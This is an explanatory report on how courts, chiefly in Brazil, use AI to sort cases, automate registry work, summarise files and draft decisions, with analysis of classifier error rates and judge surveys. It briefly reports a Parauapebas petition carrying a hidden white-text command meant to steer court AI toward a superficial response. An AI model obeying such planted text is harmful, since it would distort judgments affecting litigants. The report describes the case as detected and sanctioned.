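# AI in judicial decision support: sorting cases, running the registry, suggesting decisions, and the oversight each requires

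## What courts use AI for, and what makes a task part of the decision

AI in judicial decision support is software that helps a court get from a filed case to a judgment while a human judge keeps the power to decide. Courts use it for four kinds of work. It sorts incoming cases. It does some of the work of the registry, the office that keeps the file and moves the case along. It informs the judge by summarising the file and searching for precedents. And it suggests what the court should decide, often as a draft for the judge to correct and sign. *AI in Government*, an overview by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, France, Greece, Slovenia and Spain among the countries whose courts use such tools to route cases, summarise rulings or manage records.

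Brazil has unusually detailed figures on how its courts use AI, and its caseload explains why they want it. *Justiça*, a report in the Brazilian news magazine Veja, counts about 83 million cases awaiting judgment in June 2026 and some 19,000 judges, or 4,368 cases per judge. To clear that backlog in a year of 220 working days, each judge would have to finish about twenty cases a day, assuming no new filings. A case takes 684 days on average to reach a first judgment, according to court statistics in Veja's *O número de ações na Justiça brasileira sobre crime de racismo* (2026).

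The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which administers the Brazilian judiciary and writes its rules on AI, permits the technology only in an auxiliary role. *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) describes a manual from the judges' school of Rio de Janeiro that allows AI to take part in practically every stage of preparing a decision, from the first analysis of the case to the drafting and revision of the judgment. If a tool can be auxiliary at every stage, the label does not help identify the stages that shape the outcome, and one has to examine the work done at each.

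### One claim, from filing to judgment

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a customer sues her bank over monthly charges for an insurance policy she says she never bought. Her lawyer files a petition and attaches the bank statements.

When a petition arrives, intake classification software reads it and assigns it a type, a subject, a priority and perhaps a theme, meaning a legal question that many cases share and that a higher court settles once for all of them. The usual tool is a classifier, which has learned from thousands of past filings that people have labelled which words and patterns go with each label. For a new petition it produces a score rather than text, say 0.83 for "unauthorised bank charges". The court chooses a threshold, and the system acts on or flags any case that scores above it.

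The court's choice of threshold determines which mistakes the system makes more often. Suppose 1,000 petitions arrive in a month and 100 of them belong to the theme. With the threshold at 0.8, the system flags 80 petitions, 72 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged petitions that belong to the theme, is 72 out of 80, or 90%. Its recall, the share of petitions belonging to the theme that it flags, is 72 out of 100, or 72%. If the court lowers the threshold to 0.5, the same system might flag 130 petitions, including 95 of the 100 that belong. Recall rises to 95% and precision falls to 73%. A better classifier would improve both, but with a given classifier the court can only trade one kind of error for the other.

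Wrongly flagged cases are also easier to find than missed ones. At the higher threshold, whoever opens the flagged cases will come across the eight that don't belong there. The 28 missed petitions are among 920 that the system did not flag, and nobody has a particular reason to check those.

Courts already run such systems on a large scale. According to the OECD, Colombia's Constitutional Court receives more than 600,000 *tutela* cases (actions to protect human rights) each year, and its PretorIA system helps it pre-select the ones to review by looking for predefined legal criteria. The state court of Goiás in Brazil built Berna, which analyses incoming petitions for patterns of misuse of the courts, according to Correio Braziliense's *'Sem cuidados, não teremos Justiça', diz conselheiro do CNJ sobre IA* (2026).

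Once the customer's claim is in the system, the registry notifies the bank, records the reply, tracks the deadlines and asks for missing papers. Most of this work consists of routine orders, which are procedural steps that involve no judgment on the dispute. Software can recognise when a notice is due and prepare it. Removing personal data from documents is also registry work. The French Court of Cassation uses AI to do this before it publishes decisions, and Spain's Ministry of Justice has built tools that classify, summarise and anonymise documents.

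The bank then answers with 200 pages containing a contract, general terms and the transcript of a sales call. Someone in the judge's office has to find out what is in them, and a language model can help. A language model has learned from very large amounts of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes new text in response to an instruction. It can condense the 200 pages to one, or list precedents on unauthorised charges. At Brazil's Supreme Court, for example, a system called MARIA summarises documents, drafts reports and helps clerks identify precedents.

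The CNJ's *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, a report on the council's 2024 survey, warned that developers train language models to imitate human writing rather than to represent facts faithfully, so the models can cite precedents that do not exist. The report also said that the models cannot reason, a claim that newer models have made hard to defend without qualification. The warning about facts holds up better. Nothing in a fluent summary shows which sentences are based on the case file and which only sound as if they are.

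A model can also process text that human readers can't see. In a labour case in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, a petition contained a command to AI systems, written in white text on a white background, that would have steered them towards a superficial response. Veja reported that the court's own AI detected the command and that the court fined two lawyers 84,000 reais. One of them denied wrongdoing and said she had acted to protect her client from AI itself.

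Finally, the judge has to decide whether the customer agreed to the policy and, if she did not, what the bank owes her. An AI system's suggestion at this stage can be a score, an outcome or a finished text. Courts in Buenos Aires use ChatGPT to classify employment disputes and draft the decisions. In Peru, a system called Amauta Pro drafts protection orders in domestic violence cases.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can do the most direct harm here. Experiments have tried to measure this bias, and it can affect even a diligent judge. A judge who found the last fifty drafts sound has a fair reason to read the next one faster. If the model treated the bank's copy of a signature as proof of consent in that draft, and the judge misses the error, the customer loses the case.

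### Three tests of closeness to the decision

The CNJ assigns AI uses to risk classes according to the kind of task. This is only a rough guide, because the same task can affect decisions heavily in one office and hardly at all in another. Three questions are a better guide to a task's role in the decision: whether it applies law to the facts of the particular case, whether someone can easily undo its effect, and whether the judge sees the underlying material independently of the system.

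Judging consists of applying law to facts, so a tool that does this is part of the decision, whatever its label. How easily a step can be undone affects how much harm an error does. Whether the person responsible sees the material for themselves affects whether they could notice the error at all. The table applies these tests to one task from each of the four uses in the customer's claim.

| Use | Task | Applies law to the facts? | Easily undone? | Judge sees the material independently? |
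|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Assign the claim to a theme | In part | Yes, if someone notices | Often not |
| Registry work | Notify the bank | No | Usually: send it again | Yes, the notice is in the file |
| Informing the judge | Summarise the bank's 200 pages | Not openly | Yes, by opening the file | Only if the judge reads the file |
| Suggesting | Draft the judgment | Yes | Until the judge signs; afterwards only on appeal | Depends on the order of work |

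Notifying the bank is the easy case, but even here a mistake can be hard to undo. If the notice goes to the wrong address and the bank's deadline passes, the court may rule against the bank without it ever knowing of the claim, and sending a second notice would not be enough to fix that. Still, a human clerk can make the same mistake, and the file shows where the notice went.

Sorting can affect the outcome of a case, although it looks just as clerical. To assign the claim to a theme, the system has to match the customer's story to a legal question. If a higher court has already answered that question, the match largely decides who wins. If not, the match can put her case on hold with all the others. A lawyer who spots a mistake can ask the court to correct it, so the effect is reversible on paper. But the judge may never be able to spot it, because the judge works through the queue that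 the system has arranged. *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?", Barboza and Buss, 2026) argues that decisive stages of judging still escape the CNJ's controls. The paper has a point, at least on the test of independent sight. A sorting system can do worse on that test than a drafting tool, because the judge at least sees a bad draft but does not see a missed case.

A summary can also influence the decision, even though it decides nothing itself and the judge can always open the file. Cutting 200 pages to one requires a view of what matters, and that depends on the law. A summary that mentions the signed contract but omits the customer's objection on the sales call comes close to favoring one side. The judge could catch the omission by reading the file, but the summary is meant to save that work, and with 4,368 cases per judge, the judge may not do it. Giving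 the page for each statement makes checking easier, but it doesn't direct the judge to pages the summary left out.

Whether AI drafting is part of the decision depends largely on whether the judge decides the case before the model writes. Folhapress' *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (2026) includes interviews with two judges in São Paulo who use commercial language models for drafting in quite different ways. Guilherme Madeira Dezem reads the case and decides it before he instructs the model to write a draft based on one of his own earlier texts. He then reviews the draft. He refuses to discuss the merits with the model before he has decided because he thinks this would bias him. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho also begins with his own analysis in complex cases. In repetitive cases, he sometimes gives the model only a general instruction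 that he has refined over time. He and his staff then check the result against the file and judge whether the model's reasoning was right.

Both judges review a draft decision produced with a model. In Madeira Dezem's procedure, the model receives the outcome and supplies the wording, so the draft hardly counts as a suggestion about who should win, though its reasons can still misstate the evidence. In Corcioli's repetitive cases, the model suggests an outcome before the judge considers the file.

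One can fairly defend Corcioli's method on the ground that his general instruction contains the positions he usually takes, so he settled the legal question long ago and the model only applies his answer to the next case. He also insists that he is not delegating blindly. But the dispute is over whether this customer's case is like the earlier ones, and deciding that means applying law to facts. His method can be sound if the checking is real, but it depends on that checking much more than Madeira Dezem's does.

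### How many judges use AI, and for what

Judges who work like these two are now common. In December 2026, Veja's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* reported on a CNJ survey of 1,041 judges. The survey found that 84% use AI in their work, up from 13.3% in 2024, and that 67.1% of them use it frequently. Among the users, 67.3% draft procedural documents with it, 66.1% summarise case files, and 56.1% revise or improve legal texts. More than a third use it to search for case law, legislation or precedents.

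Judges' own use of AI is therefore concentrated in the work closest to the decision. If 67.3% of the 84% draft with AI, about 57% of all the judges surveyed do. Sorting and registry work hardly appear in such answers because courts, not individual judges, set up those systems. The councils' inventories cover them. The CNJ's *Mapeamento de projetos e iniciativas de inteligência artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) counted 157 AI projects in 43 courts, and a member of the council told Correio Braziliense in February 2026 that Sinapses, its platform for court-built models, held 174. An inventory of projects doesn't show how many cases each one affects.

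The jump from 13.3% to 84% should be interpreted carefully. In the earlier survey, the CNJ sent a form to the official e-mail address of every active judge and court employee and kept it open from 16 May to 15 June 2024. Of 18,464 judges, 1,681 (9.1%) replied. Of those, 49.4% had used a generative AI tool at least once, but the question covered private life and study as well as work. Only 224 of them appear to have ticked the box for professional life. That is 13.3% of the 1,681 who replied, so it is very likely the source of the 2024 figure.

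If so, the older number is the share of judges who had ever used generative AI professionally, while the newer one, according to Veja, is the share who use "artificial intelligence" at work. A judge who relies on a court's search tool or on automatic transcription might answer yes to the broader question and no to the narrower one. The 2024 form also had a separate box for people who had only run some tests, and some judges who had tried a chatbot on a real case may have ticked that instead. Veja's account doesn't include the wording of the 2026 questions or explain how the CNJ chose its 1,041 judges, so the sixfold increase is best treated as approximate.

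The conclusion that adoption rose steeply is much safer. In 2024, 49.4% had ever tried such a tool for any purpose, and that is the most generous figure for the year. Two years later, 84% used one at work. Habits also changed. In 2024, between 75% and 80% of users described their use as rare or occasional.

The CNJ's 2024 survey may also have selection bias, because people of any age who care about generative AI may be more likely to answer a form about it. The CNJ argued in its report that the sample had no such bias because the respondents resembled the whole judiciary in age and gender, but this resemblance does not rule it out. The bias could affect the results, since judges in the sample who were studying or teaching used the tools more than their colleagues, a difference that matching by age and gender would not remove. The same doubt applies to the 2026 questionnaires, which went to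 roughly one judge in eighteen, unless the CNJ drew the names at random.

The most important figure is the 97.1% of judges surveyed in 2026 who said that they always review what the tools produce. Nothing suggests that they were insincere, and 87.5% named invented decisions and case law among the risks. But "review" can mean comparing the output with the file, checking that the cited precedents exist, or reading quickly for tone, so Madeira Dezem and Corcioli could both truthfully give the same answer. Self-reports cannot establish how many errors a review misses, because judges do not know about the errors they missed.

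A judge's assurance that he reviews AI-assisted decisions can be far from accurate, even if it is sincere. In Balsas, a town in the north-eastern Brazilian state of Maranhão, one judge went from an average of 80 decisions a month to 969, Veja reported. In April 2026 the judiciary suspended him and began an investigation after repeated errors and contradictory passages turned up in his judgments. He admitted using AI but maintained that he had followed all the CNJ's recommendations. In a month of 22 eight-hour working days, 969 decisions leave about eleven minutes for each. This extreme case proves nothing about the other 19,000 judges, but it does explain why a court might want to look at output and reading time as well as judges' answers on a form.

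Judges also cannot report AI use that their assistants don't tell them about. Assistants start much of a judge's drafting, and according to the CNJ, about 85% of them did not disclose their use of AI in 2024. Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge in Guarulhos who discourages AI in her team, told Folhapress that she asks her staff to tell her when they use it and for what. She said that when staff work without AI, she knows each person's weak points and where to check more closely, but a text produced with AI can seem good and be made up.

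Parties to a case know even less, since 62.1% of judges who use AI told the CNJ in 2026 that they never say so in their documents, and 5.5% said they always do. The tools are mostly commercial. Of these judges, 59.8% use Gemini, 56.4% ChatGPT, 35% Claude and 34.6% NotebookLM, and 58.6% pay for a subscription themselves. Records can't fully replace self-reports because, although the CNJ requires courts' internal systems to automatically log the use of generative AI in drafting, those systems have no direct way to log what a judge types into a private account.

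In the 2026 survey, 91.7% of the judges said that AI had cut the time their tasks take, and 80.4% said that it had improved the quality of their work. The first belief is plausible, and timing the tasks could test it. Testing the second would require readers to compare judgments without knowing which ones a model had helped to write. The mood has also changed since 2024, when 48.9% of the judges who had tried the tools complained that they did not trust the results. The CNJ welcomed this distrust as some protection against automation bias. Judges who now think the tools improve their work may well have lost part of that protection, even if nearly all of them can still name the risks.

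Outside Brazil, the OECD reports how much time one drafting tool saves, but not how many judges use such tools. In Peru, Amauta Pro cut the time to draft a protection order from three hours to 40 seconds, which can matter a great deal to a person in danger at home. The figure covers only the writing. The judge still needs as long as before to read the complaint and assess the risk, and once drafting takes 40 seconds, reading less is almost the only way left to save time.

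## Sorting incoming cases

Sorting tools save time at the start of a case, before a judge has read anything, rather than near the end, as drafting tools do. *VICTOR* (Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues, 2020) reports that Brazil's Supreme Court used to receive about 42,000 cases every six months and that its staff needed some 22,000 hours to sort them, or roughly half an hour per case. The paper describes software meant to take over part of this work. It shows how intake classification works in unusual detail, because the team published the data along with the scores.

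Intake classification is usually a chain of programs, each working on what the previous one produced. For the customer who is suing her bank over insurance she says she never bought, the chain might look like this:

| Step | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | The plain text of each page | The next program; normally nobody reads it |
| Document type | A label such as "petition" or "judgment" | The next program, and staff looking for a document in the file |
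| Subject or theme | A score for each theme, and a label if the score passes the threshold | Registry staff, or software that moves the case |
| Grouping | A list of similar cases | Registry staff, then the judge |
| Priority | A rank or an urgency flag | Whoever takes the next case from the queue |
| Routing | A place in a queue, sometimes with a draft attached | The judge's assistants, then the judge |

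Few courts use all six steps, and the order varies. But a mistake in an early step usually carries into later ones, and people rarely look at what the early steps produce.

### From a scanned file to a theme

Most cases reached the Supreme Court as PDF files of scanned paper, often with stamps, stains and handwriting. About a tenth of the files contained several documents run together without an index. VICTOR's software first checked each file for embedded text. If there was none, or it was too poor to use, the software extracted text from the page images using optical character recognition. It then reduced words to their stems, removed very common ones and joined each reference to a statute into a single term.

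Extracting text and labelling documents isn't legal work, but every later step depends on it. The developers of Berna, the Goiás state court's system, found that they could not extract text from some petitions because lawyers had filed them as images, and that others had the wrong document type. No classifier can assign a theme or group to a petition without usable text. Courts have also found filings with hidden instructions for AI systems, so they cannot assume that extracted text is harmless.

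The next program labels each page by document type. VICTOR had six types: the lower-court decision under review, the appeal, a further motion about the appeal, court orders, judgments, and "others". The last type made up 91% of the pages in the test set, which makes the scores easy to misread. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number (twice their product divided by their sum). A program that calls every page "other" would score 87% if each type counts in proportion to its pages, but 16% if all six types count equally.

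Their best model classified each page from its first 500 words, then used the neighbouring pages to correct the labels, since a page of a judgment is usually followed by another page of the same judgment. It reached 95% on the weighted measure and 75% on the equal one. The lower figure is more useful to a clerk trying to find the appeal in a thick file. The model labelled about 45% of the first pages of appeals as "other".

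VICTOR's final task was to assign themes to appeals. The full dataset has 45,532 appeals, with 692,966 documents and about 4.6 million pages. It covers the 28 most frequent themes, plus one class for all the rest. An appeal can belong to several themes, so the researchers trained a separate classifier for each of the 29 classes and assigned a theme whenever its score reached 0.5. The best method combined 500 small decision trees that used word frequencies. Its F1 was about 90% when weighted by the number of appeals in each class and 88% when all classes counted equally, although scores for single themes ranged from 69% to nearly 100%.

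In a test on 1,486 appeals, removing the "other" pages lowered the weighted F1 for finding the theme from 90% to 85%, and for one theme from 86% to 34%, although the court's experts had expected those pages to be of little use. The paper does not establish what in those pages helped. It could have been relevant detail, or something incidental, like the standard wording of a court where a certain dispute was common. A classifier that relied on such wording would do worse once the same dispute spread to other courts. The test could not have revealed this, because the researchers split the appeals at random and kept the mix of themes the same in every part.

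These scores are now dated, and they measure how well 2020 methods agreed with labels from the court's experts on stored appeals, not how the software performed in daily use. Luz de Araujo and colleagues returned to labelling pages in *Sequence-aware multimodal page classification of Brazilian legal documents* (2022). A court building such a system today would probably try a language model first.

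*GLARE* (2024) treats theme assignment as a search problem, using 7,967 special appeals (appeals on questions of federal law) and 190 themes, compared with VICTOR's 28. The median appeal has 3,980 words and the median theme description only 36, so the method has to match a long, untidy document to a sentence or two. This is harder than VICTOR's task, but a search can in principle include a new theme as soon as the court has written its description, whereas a classifier first needs past examples.

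### Grouping cases by their wording

Grouping software compares filings with one another, so it does not need a list of themes. The best argument for grouping is equal treatment. Castro Júnior, Calixto and Castro (2020), in *Aplicação da Inteligência Artificial na identificação de conexões*, used Berna to look for identical petitions in the panels that hear small-claims appeals in Goiás. One petition appeared in nine cases across three panels. The court's case system had not linked these cases, so the panels could have given nine people with the same claim different answers. Berna found related cases for almost 20% of the cases pending before the panels and more than 8% of those pending in the state capital's small-claims courts.

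The 2020 version of Berna first split each petition into facts, legal argument and request. It looked for phrases that usually open those parts, with a small neural network as a fallback. Then it reduced the facts and the argument to a set of distinct words and compared the sets using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of words two petitions share divided by the number of different words they contain together. Berna grouped petitions that scored 0.95 or more.

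That requirement is strict, but it can still group cases that differ in substance. Suppose two petitions against the bank have 400 distinct words each and share 390. Together they contain 410, so the score is 390/410, or 0.951, and the petitions go into the same group. The ten words unique to each petition may be the ones that matter, for instance if one customer writes that the bank forged her signature and the other that it pressured him into signing. The measure also ignores word order and repetition. But if two lawyers describe the same dispute in their own words, the score is very unlikely to come near 0.95. Berna therefore mainly detected petitions written from the same template, which is still useful because, as its developers point out, many petitions follow templates from the internet.

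Castro Júnior and colleagues reported a precision of 96% for Berna, but their figure is recall. Of the 200 petitions they used, 50 had the same facts and legal argument, and Berna put 48 of these into one group. Calculating precision would also require knowing how many of the other 150 petitions ended up in that group, which the article doesn't report. They also used the same 200 petitions to justify the 0.95 threshold, so the test was not independent. It shows that Berna could find one group of near-copies, but it doesn't establish a general accuracy of 96%.

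The system has since spread. The CNJ launched it nationally in December 2025 and took over its governance, according to *BERNA* (2026), the user manual from the court of Goiás (TJGO). An earlier TJGO report on courts that adopted it, *Relatório de Atividades Berna*, is enthusiastic but has almost no numbers. It says that in the state of Ceará the stock of repetitive cases fell in less than six months, and that judges decided similar cases in blocks without any loss of quality. It does not give the size of the fall or explain how anyone assessed the quality. A committee in Ceará monitors the rate of correct classifications, which would be more informative, but the report omits it. The court of Amazonas set an initial target of automating at least 45% of the steps that put a case before the judge. A court could reach that target with a poor classifier, because it measures only how much work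 the software does.

The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law, uses its grouping system Athos more cautiously. According to the STJ's *Manual Accordes* (2024), staff first study a legal question and enter the thesis, together with model cases. Athos then groups similar cases, and the staff select those that could represent the whole dispute. If the court accepts them, it can use them to settle the question for all the others. Athos appears to have no published error rate, but a moderate one would be tolerable for this purpose, because the staff need only a few good examples out of perhaps thousands of appeals and they read the candidates themselves. Errors would matter more if the court used the same groups to decide which appeals to suspend, since each wrongly included case would mean suspending someone's appeal by mistake.

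An independent accuracy figure is available for KAIROS, a model that grew out of a project for the CNJ and groups cases by the similarity of their documents. In an undergraduate thesis, Barros (2023) reports that it was 77.79% accurate against a reference set made for the project. The data and method differ from Berna's, so the results can't be used to rank the two systems. But the KAIROS result suggests that grouping gets difficult when filings are not close copies of each other.

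### Ranking and routing

When a court can't hear every case that reaches it, the order of the queue matters even more. In Colombia, judges must send every ruling in a *tutela* case to the Constitutional Court for possible review. In 2019 the court received about 12,000 files a week and issued 404 judgments from this process in the whole year. Saavedra and Upegui (2021), in *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases*, describe how the court selected cases before it introduced software. Law students wrote short summaries under the supervision of a nine-member unit. Two justices, drawn by lot each month, chose from the cases that the unit or either justice had preselected or that a citizen had asked them to consider.

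The Constitutional Court first tried out Prometea, a system from Argentina. Its developers announced that it had analysed 2,016 rulings in two minutes and suggested the 32 most urgent. A court would also need to know how many of the remaining 1,984 were urgent. After the trial, the Constitutional Court noted problems with data quality, as well as variables that could bias the results.

PretorIA, which came out of this trial, is more modest. Court staff define categories, and the system marks whether each one occurs in a ruling. Staff can then read the results on summary sheets, search by category or compile statistics. People still select the cases. Saavedra and Upegui wrote before the system went into operation, when the court was preparing a pilot on the right to health, so their study can't show how accurate the labels are in daily use.

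Labelling cases is probably better than ranking them by urgency, because anyone can check a label like "refusal of a medicine" by reading the ruling, but reading it can't confirm that a case is the 17th most urgent that week. Labels can still turn into a ranking if staff with 12,000 files a week open only those with certain labels. Selection by people also had problems. A justice faced allegations that he had taken bribes to influence which cases the court chose, and the scandal led to stricter selection rules.

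Routing is the step at which a case's label begins to determine where the case goes. In Goiás, some of Berna's functions only alert registry staff that a petition resembles others, or that it may fall under a question the court is settling for a whole group of cases. Other functions require the judge's signature on an enrolment form. With these, Berna can send new cases straight to the judge's office without human action and place each one in a queue for its subject. When it does so, it deletes the registry's pending task to check the new case.

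Each queue can also have a standard text. Every fifteen minutes, a connected program inserts the draft order or decision the judge's office has set for that queue into the cases Berna has forwarded. An assistant checks whether the template fits, and the judge reviews and signs it. Either can edit or delete it. Six of the nine labels in TJGO's manual concern the first order in a case, including one for claims by state teachers for the national minimum salary. A wrong first order is often easy to correct, but a single similarity score determines both the queue and the draft, and the first person to look at the case sees a finished text next to it.

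### How many flags are wrong

A classifier can miss very few relevant cases and still be wrong about roughly half of those it flags. Suppose 200 of 10,000 incoming filings belong to a theme. A classifier with 95% recall flags 190 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,800, that adds 196 filings. Only 190 of the 386 flagged filings then belong to the theme, a precision of 49%.

This happens because the theme is rare, so a small percentage of the many filings outside it can outnumber nearly all of the few within it. If 2,000 of the 10,000 filings belonged to the theme, the same classifier would produce 1,900 right flags and 160 wrong ones, a precision of 92%. If only 20 did, it would produce 19 right flags and about 200 wrong ones, and precision would drop to 9%. A court can't simply carry over a precision figure from one theme to another, or from a test set where the theme is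 common to a registry where it is rare.

Overall accuracy is even less helpful. In the example with 200 filings, the classifier handles 9,794 of the 10,000 correctly, or 97.9%. A program that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

The next table shows the same classifier at three thresholds. The middle row is the example above, and the other two use invented but plausible rates:

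| Threshold | Right flags | Missed cases | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (recall 80%, flags 0.5% of other filings) | 160 | 40 | 49 | 77% |
| Middle (recall 95%, flags 2%) | 190 | 10 | 196 | 49% |
| Low (recall 99%, flags 6%) | 198 | 2 | 588 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 30 more cases but adds 147 wrong flags, about five for each extra case. Lowering it from middle to low finds eight more cases and adds 392 wrong flags, or 49 for each. Whether the extra cases justify the wrong flags depends on what a flag does. If it only prompts a clerk to check the filing, and each check takes three minutes, the middle threshold requires about 19 hours of work, compared with 500 hours for checking all 10,000 filings. The middle threshold's precision of 49% is acceptable for that use.

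If a flag suspends the case automatically, the same classifier freezes the cases of 196 people who have nothing to do with the theme. A court that suspends cases automatically needs a much higher threshold, and it then has to accept more missed cases or find them another way. A single threshold for both alerts and automatic suspensions will be wrong for at least one of them, though it is convenient for whoever runs the software. A court can also easily keep an old threshold by accident when it turns an alert into an automatic step.

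### Where sorting fails

Rare types of cases cause problems even before anyone chooses a threshold. VICTOR covered 28 themes and put all other appeals in class 0. Of the 1,486 appeals in the test, 832 (56%) were in this class. The classifier recognised the class with an F1 above 90%, but a clerk learns from the label only that the appeal concerns something less common. Scores for named themes with four or fewer test cases ranged from 0 to 100%, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that such scores are unreliable. A court therefore knows least about how well its software handles unusual cases, where the software has the fewest examples to learn from.

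Categories also change with the law. A higher court may settle a theme, narrow it or overrule its earlier answer, while lawyers go on filing petitions in the same words. The classifier will then keep assigning the old label with the same confidence. One of Berna's labels concerns the postponement of the financial effects of state law no. 19,122. If the legislature amended that law, somebody would have to notice that the label and its draft no longer fit. TJGO makes the judge responsible for keeping the settings up to date, but the enrolment has no end date and does not lapse when a new judge takes over the court, so the new judge could spend months signing drafts that a predecessor chose.

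Urgent cases are difficult to sort because the urgency may lie in a detail. The bank customer might mention on page 14 that the monthly charges leave her unable to pay for her heart medication. The rest of her petition looks like hundreds of others about bank charges, so a program that ranks by subject will put it among them. Berna's automatic forwarding leaves out cases with legal priority, because the court's case system sends those to the judge as soon as someone registers them. This safeguard is sensible, but it seems to depend on correct registration, and it does not help a person whose urgent need falls outside the legal categories. The customer's case can also drop in the ranking because the software moves others up, which leaves no wrong label for anyone to find.

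The most serious error in grouping cases is to treat a distinct case as one of many. Suppose a higher court is about to decide whether banks may require customers to buy insurance with a loan. Hundreds of people are suing over this, using the same template. Another customer's lawyer uses that template too, but the customer claims that she never signed anything. If the software puts her case with the others and the judge suspends the group, she has to wait for a ruling on a question her case does not raise. If the higher court then sides with the banks, the judge may dismiss her claim with the rest, without anyone having examined the signature.

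This could happen early in a case. Castro Júnior and colleagues suggest that judges compare Berna's groups with precedents to apply Article 332 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which allows a judge to reject a claim at the outset if it contradicts settled case law. They leave the decision to the judge. But a judge who goes through eighty near-identical petitions has little reason to expect that one of them is different, and the similarity score makes a difference seem even less likely.

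### When a sorting error decides the case

A sorting error decides a case in practice if nobody reads the filing before the label takes effect, or if the person who reads it no longer has the means or time to undo the effect. Whether this happens depends on what follows the label, whatever risk class the rules assign to the software. The alert about similar cases in Goiás doesn't decide anything, because a clerk has to act on it. But a suspension can do serious harm if, for example, the customer needs the money for medication now, because a correct judgment three years later won't make up for the delay.

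In Colombia, missing a case can be final. If nobody preselects a *tutela* ruling and no citizen asks for its selection, the two justices never consider it. Nobody has a right to selection, and a refusal cannot be appealed. The Ombudsman, the Attorney General, a justice of the court and the state's legal defence agency can insist on a second look, but only within 15 calendar days. After that, the file goes back to the first court for archiving. At least one judge has already decided the case, so a sorting error leaves an existing ruling in place and does not deprive anyone of a hearing, but if that ruling was wrong, the error removes the last realistic chance to correct it.

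Whether a party can notice a sorting error depends on the kind of error. When a case is wrongly included in a theme, the error is usually visible, because an order to suspend or dismiss the case has to refer to the theme. The customer's lawyer can compare the theme with the petition, show that her case is different and ask the judge to let it proceed, as Brazilian procedural law allows. But the lawyer has to read the order carefully and not assume the suspension is routine, and lawyers who file hundreds of template petitions may be less likely to do that.

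The court can make such errors easier to find. One of Berna's optional functions adds a document to the case file that lists similar cases, with their numbers, courts, filing dates and current status. A party who can open this list could look up a few of the cases and check whether they are like hers. Only staff can see the standard alerts, so if a clerk accepts a wrong one, the party learns the result but not the comparison that led to it.

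People whose cases the software misses or ranks too low have almost no way to notice the error. A Colombian applicant can see from the published order that the court did not select her case, but the court doesn't have to give its reasons, so she can't tell whether two justices considered the ruling or no one saw it because a label was missing. The bank customer only sees that her case is taking a long time, which is normal in Brazil. Only the court can discover these errors, for example by having someone read a random sample of the filings that the software did not flag.

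## Registry work, case summaries and the search for precedents

Once a case has been assigned to a queue, the registry keeps the record complete and tracks deadlines until a judge is ready to decide. Someone also has to find out what is in the file and which precedents apply. Software can help with all of this, but a court will usually notice errors in a tool's output much more easily than omissions from it.

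### Clerical tasks

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Typical error | What it can cost a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docketing | A filed document and the form sent with it | An entry in the case record, or a return to the sender | Wrong case number or document type | A filing that the judge never sees |
| Calculating deadlines | The date of a notice, the rule, the calendar | The last day to act | A missing holiday | The right to reply or appeal |
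| Routine orders | The state of the file | A notice or a request for papers | A request for a paper already filed | Delay, or dismissal if the party doesn't answer |
| Transcription | A recording of the hearing | A written record | A missing "not" | Testimony that means the opposite |
| Anonymisation | A judgment | A version for publication | A name left in | Privacy that the court can't restore |

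Some American courts have automated much of their docketing, the entry of each filed document in the case record. Tyler Technologies, which sells the software, explained it to a Texas judicial committee in *Tyler's CSI Solution Demo* (2023). One program monitors the queue and locks each new filing for automated review. Another downloads the PDF and classifies it, and a third compares the sender's form entries with the document's contents. The last two accept or return the filing and update the clerk's case system.

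Comparing the form with the petition can reveal errors, such as a case number mistyped by the customer's lawyer. The *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), a survey by the CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, describes a different approach in LexNET, the platform Spanish lawyers use to send documents to courts. LexNET extracts names and other details from the document and fills in the routing form itself. This saves the lawyer some typing, but the lawyer has to check the form because there is no separately typed version to compare it with if the software misreads a detail.

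Palm Beach County, Florida, began automating its registry with frequent, simple filings, according to Tyler Technologies' *On the Docket*. Nine bots now do the work of 45 full-time employees, and 42% of filings go through without human review, according to a presentation by the South Dakota Unified Judicial System. Tyler Technologies put the saving at $1.9 million a year. That is about $42,000 per job, so the staffing and dollar figures may well describe the same saving. Neither figure measures how many of the unreviewed filings ended up in the wrong place, and the county would have to check a sample to find out.

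The Court Technology Bulletin (2017) carried a supplier's announcement that its software robots enter data "with zero mistakes". This may be true of typing, because a program copies a number exactly, but the program can still take the number from the wrong line of the document. In an early test in Okaloosa County, Florida, the software took about two minutes to do work that took a person seven.

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which advises American courts, gives a less flattering account of the same supplier's software in Texas, where it checks whether electronic filings meet minimum standards. According to NCSC's *Improving document processing with automation*, the software was about 60% accurate at first. Accuracy rose to almost 95% after staff reviewed its decisions and fed in data from each clerk's office. NCSC calls this better than human performance but gives no figure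 for human accuracy.

If software processes 95% of filings correctly, a court that receives 10,000 a month will still have 500 processed wrongly, and some of these errors do more harm than others. If the software accepts a defective filing, a clerk can usually correct the problem later. If it returns a valid filing on the last day of a deadline, the sender may lose the right to file it. Courts should therefore measure wrongful returns separately.

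The number of returned filings can't by itself show how often the software is right. In Tarrant County, Texas, the software processed 12,240 filings in three courts between January and early November 2023, and Tyler Technologies reported that only seven were returned. That count doesn't show whether those seven should have been returned or whether any of the accepted filings should have been. The software also handled only 16% of those courts' filings, and if these were mostly simple, few would have needed returning.

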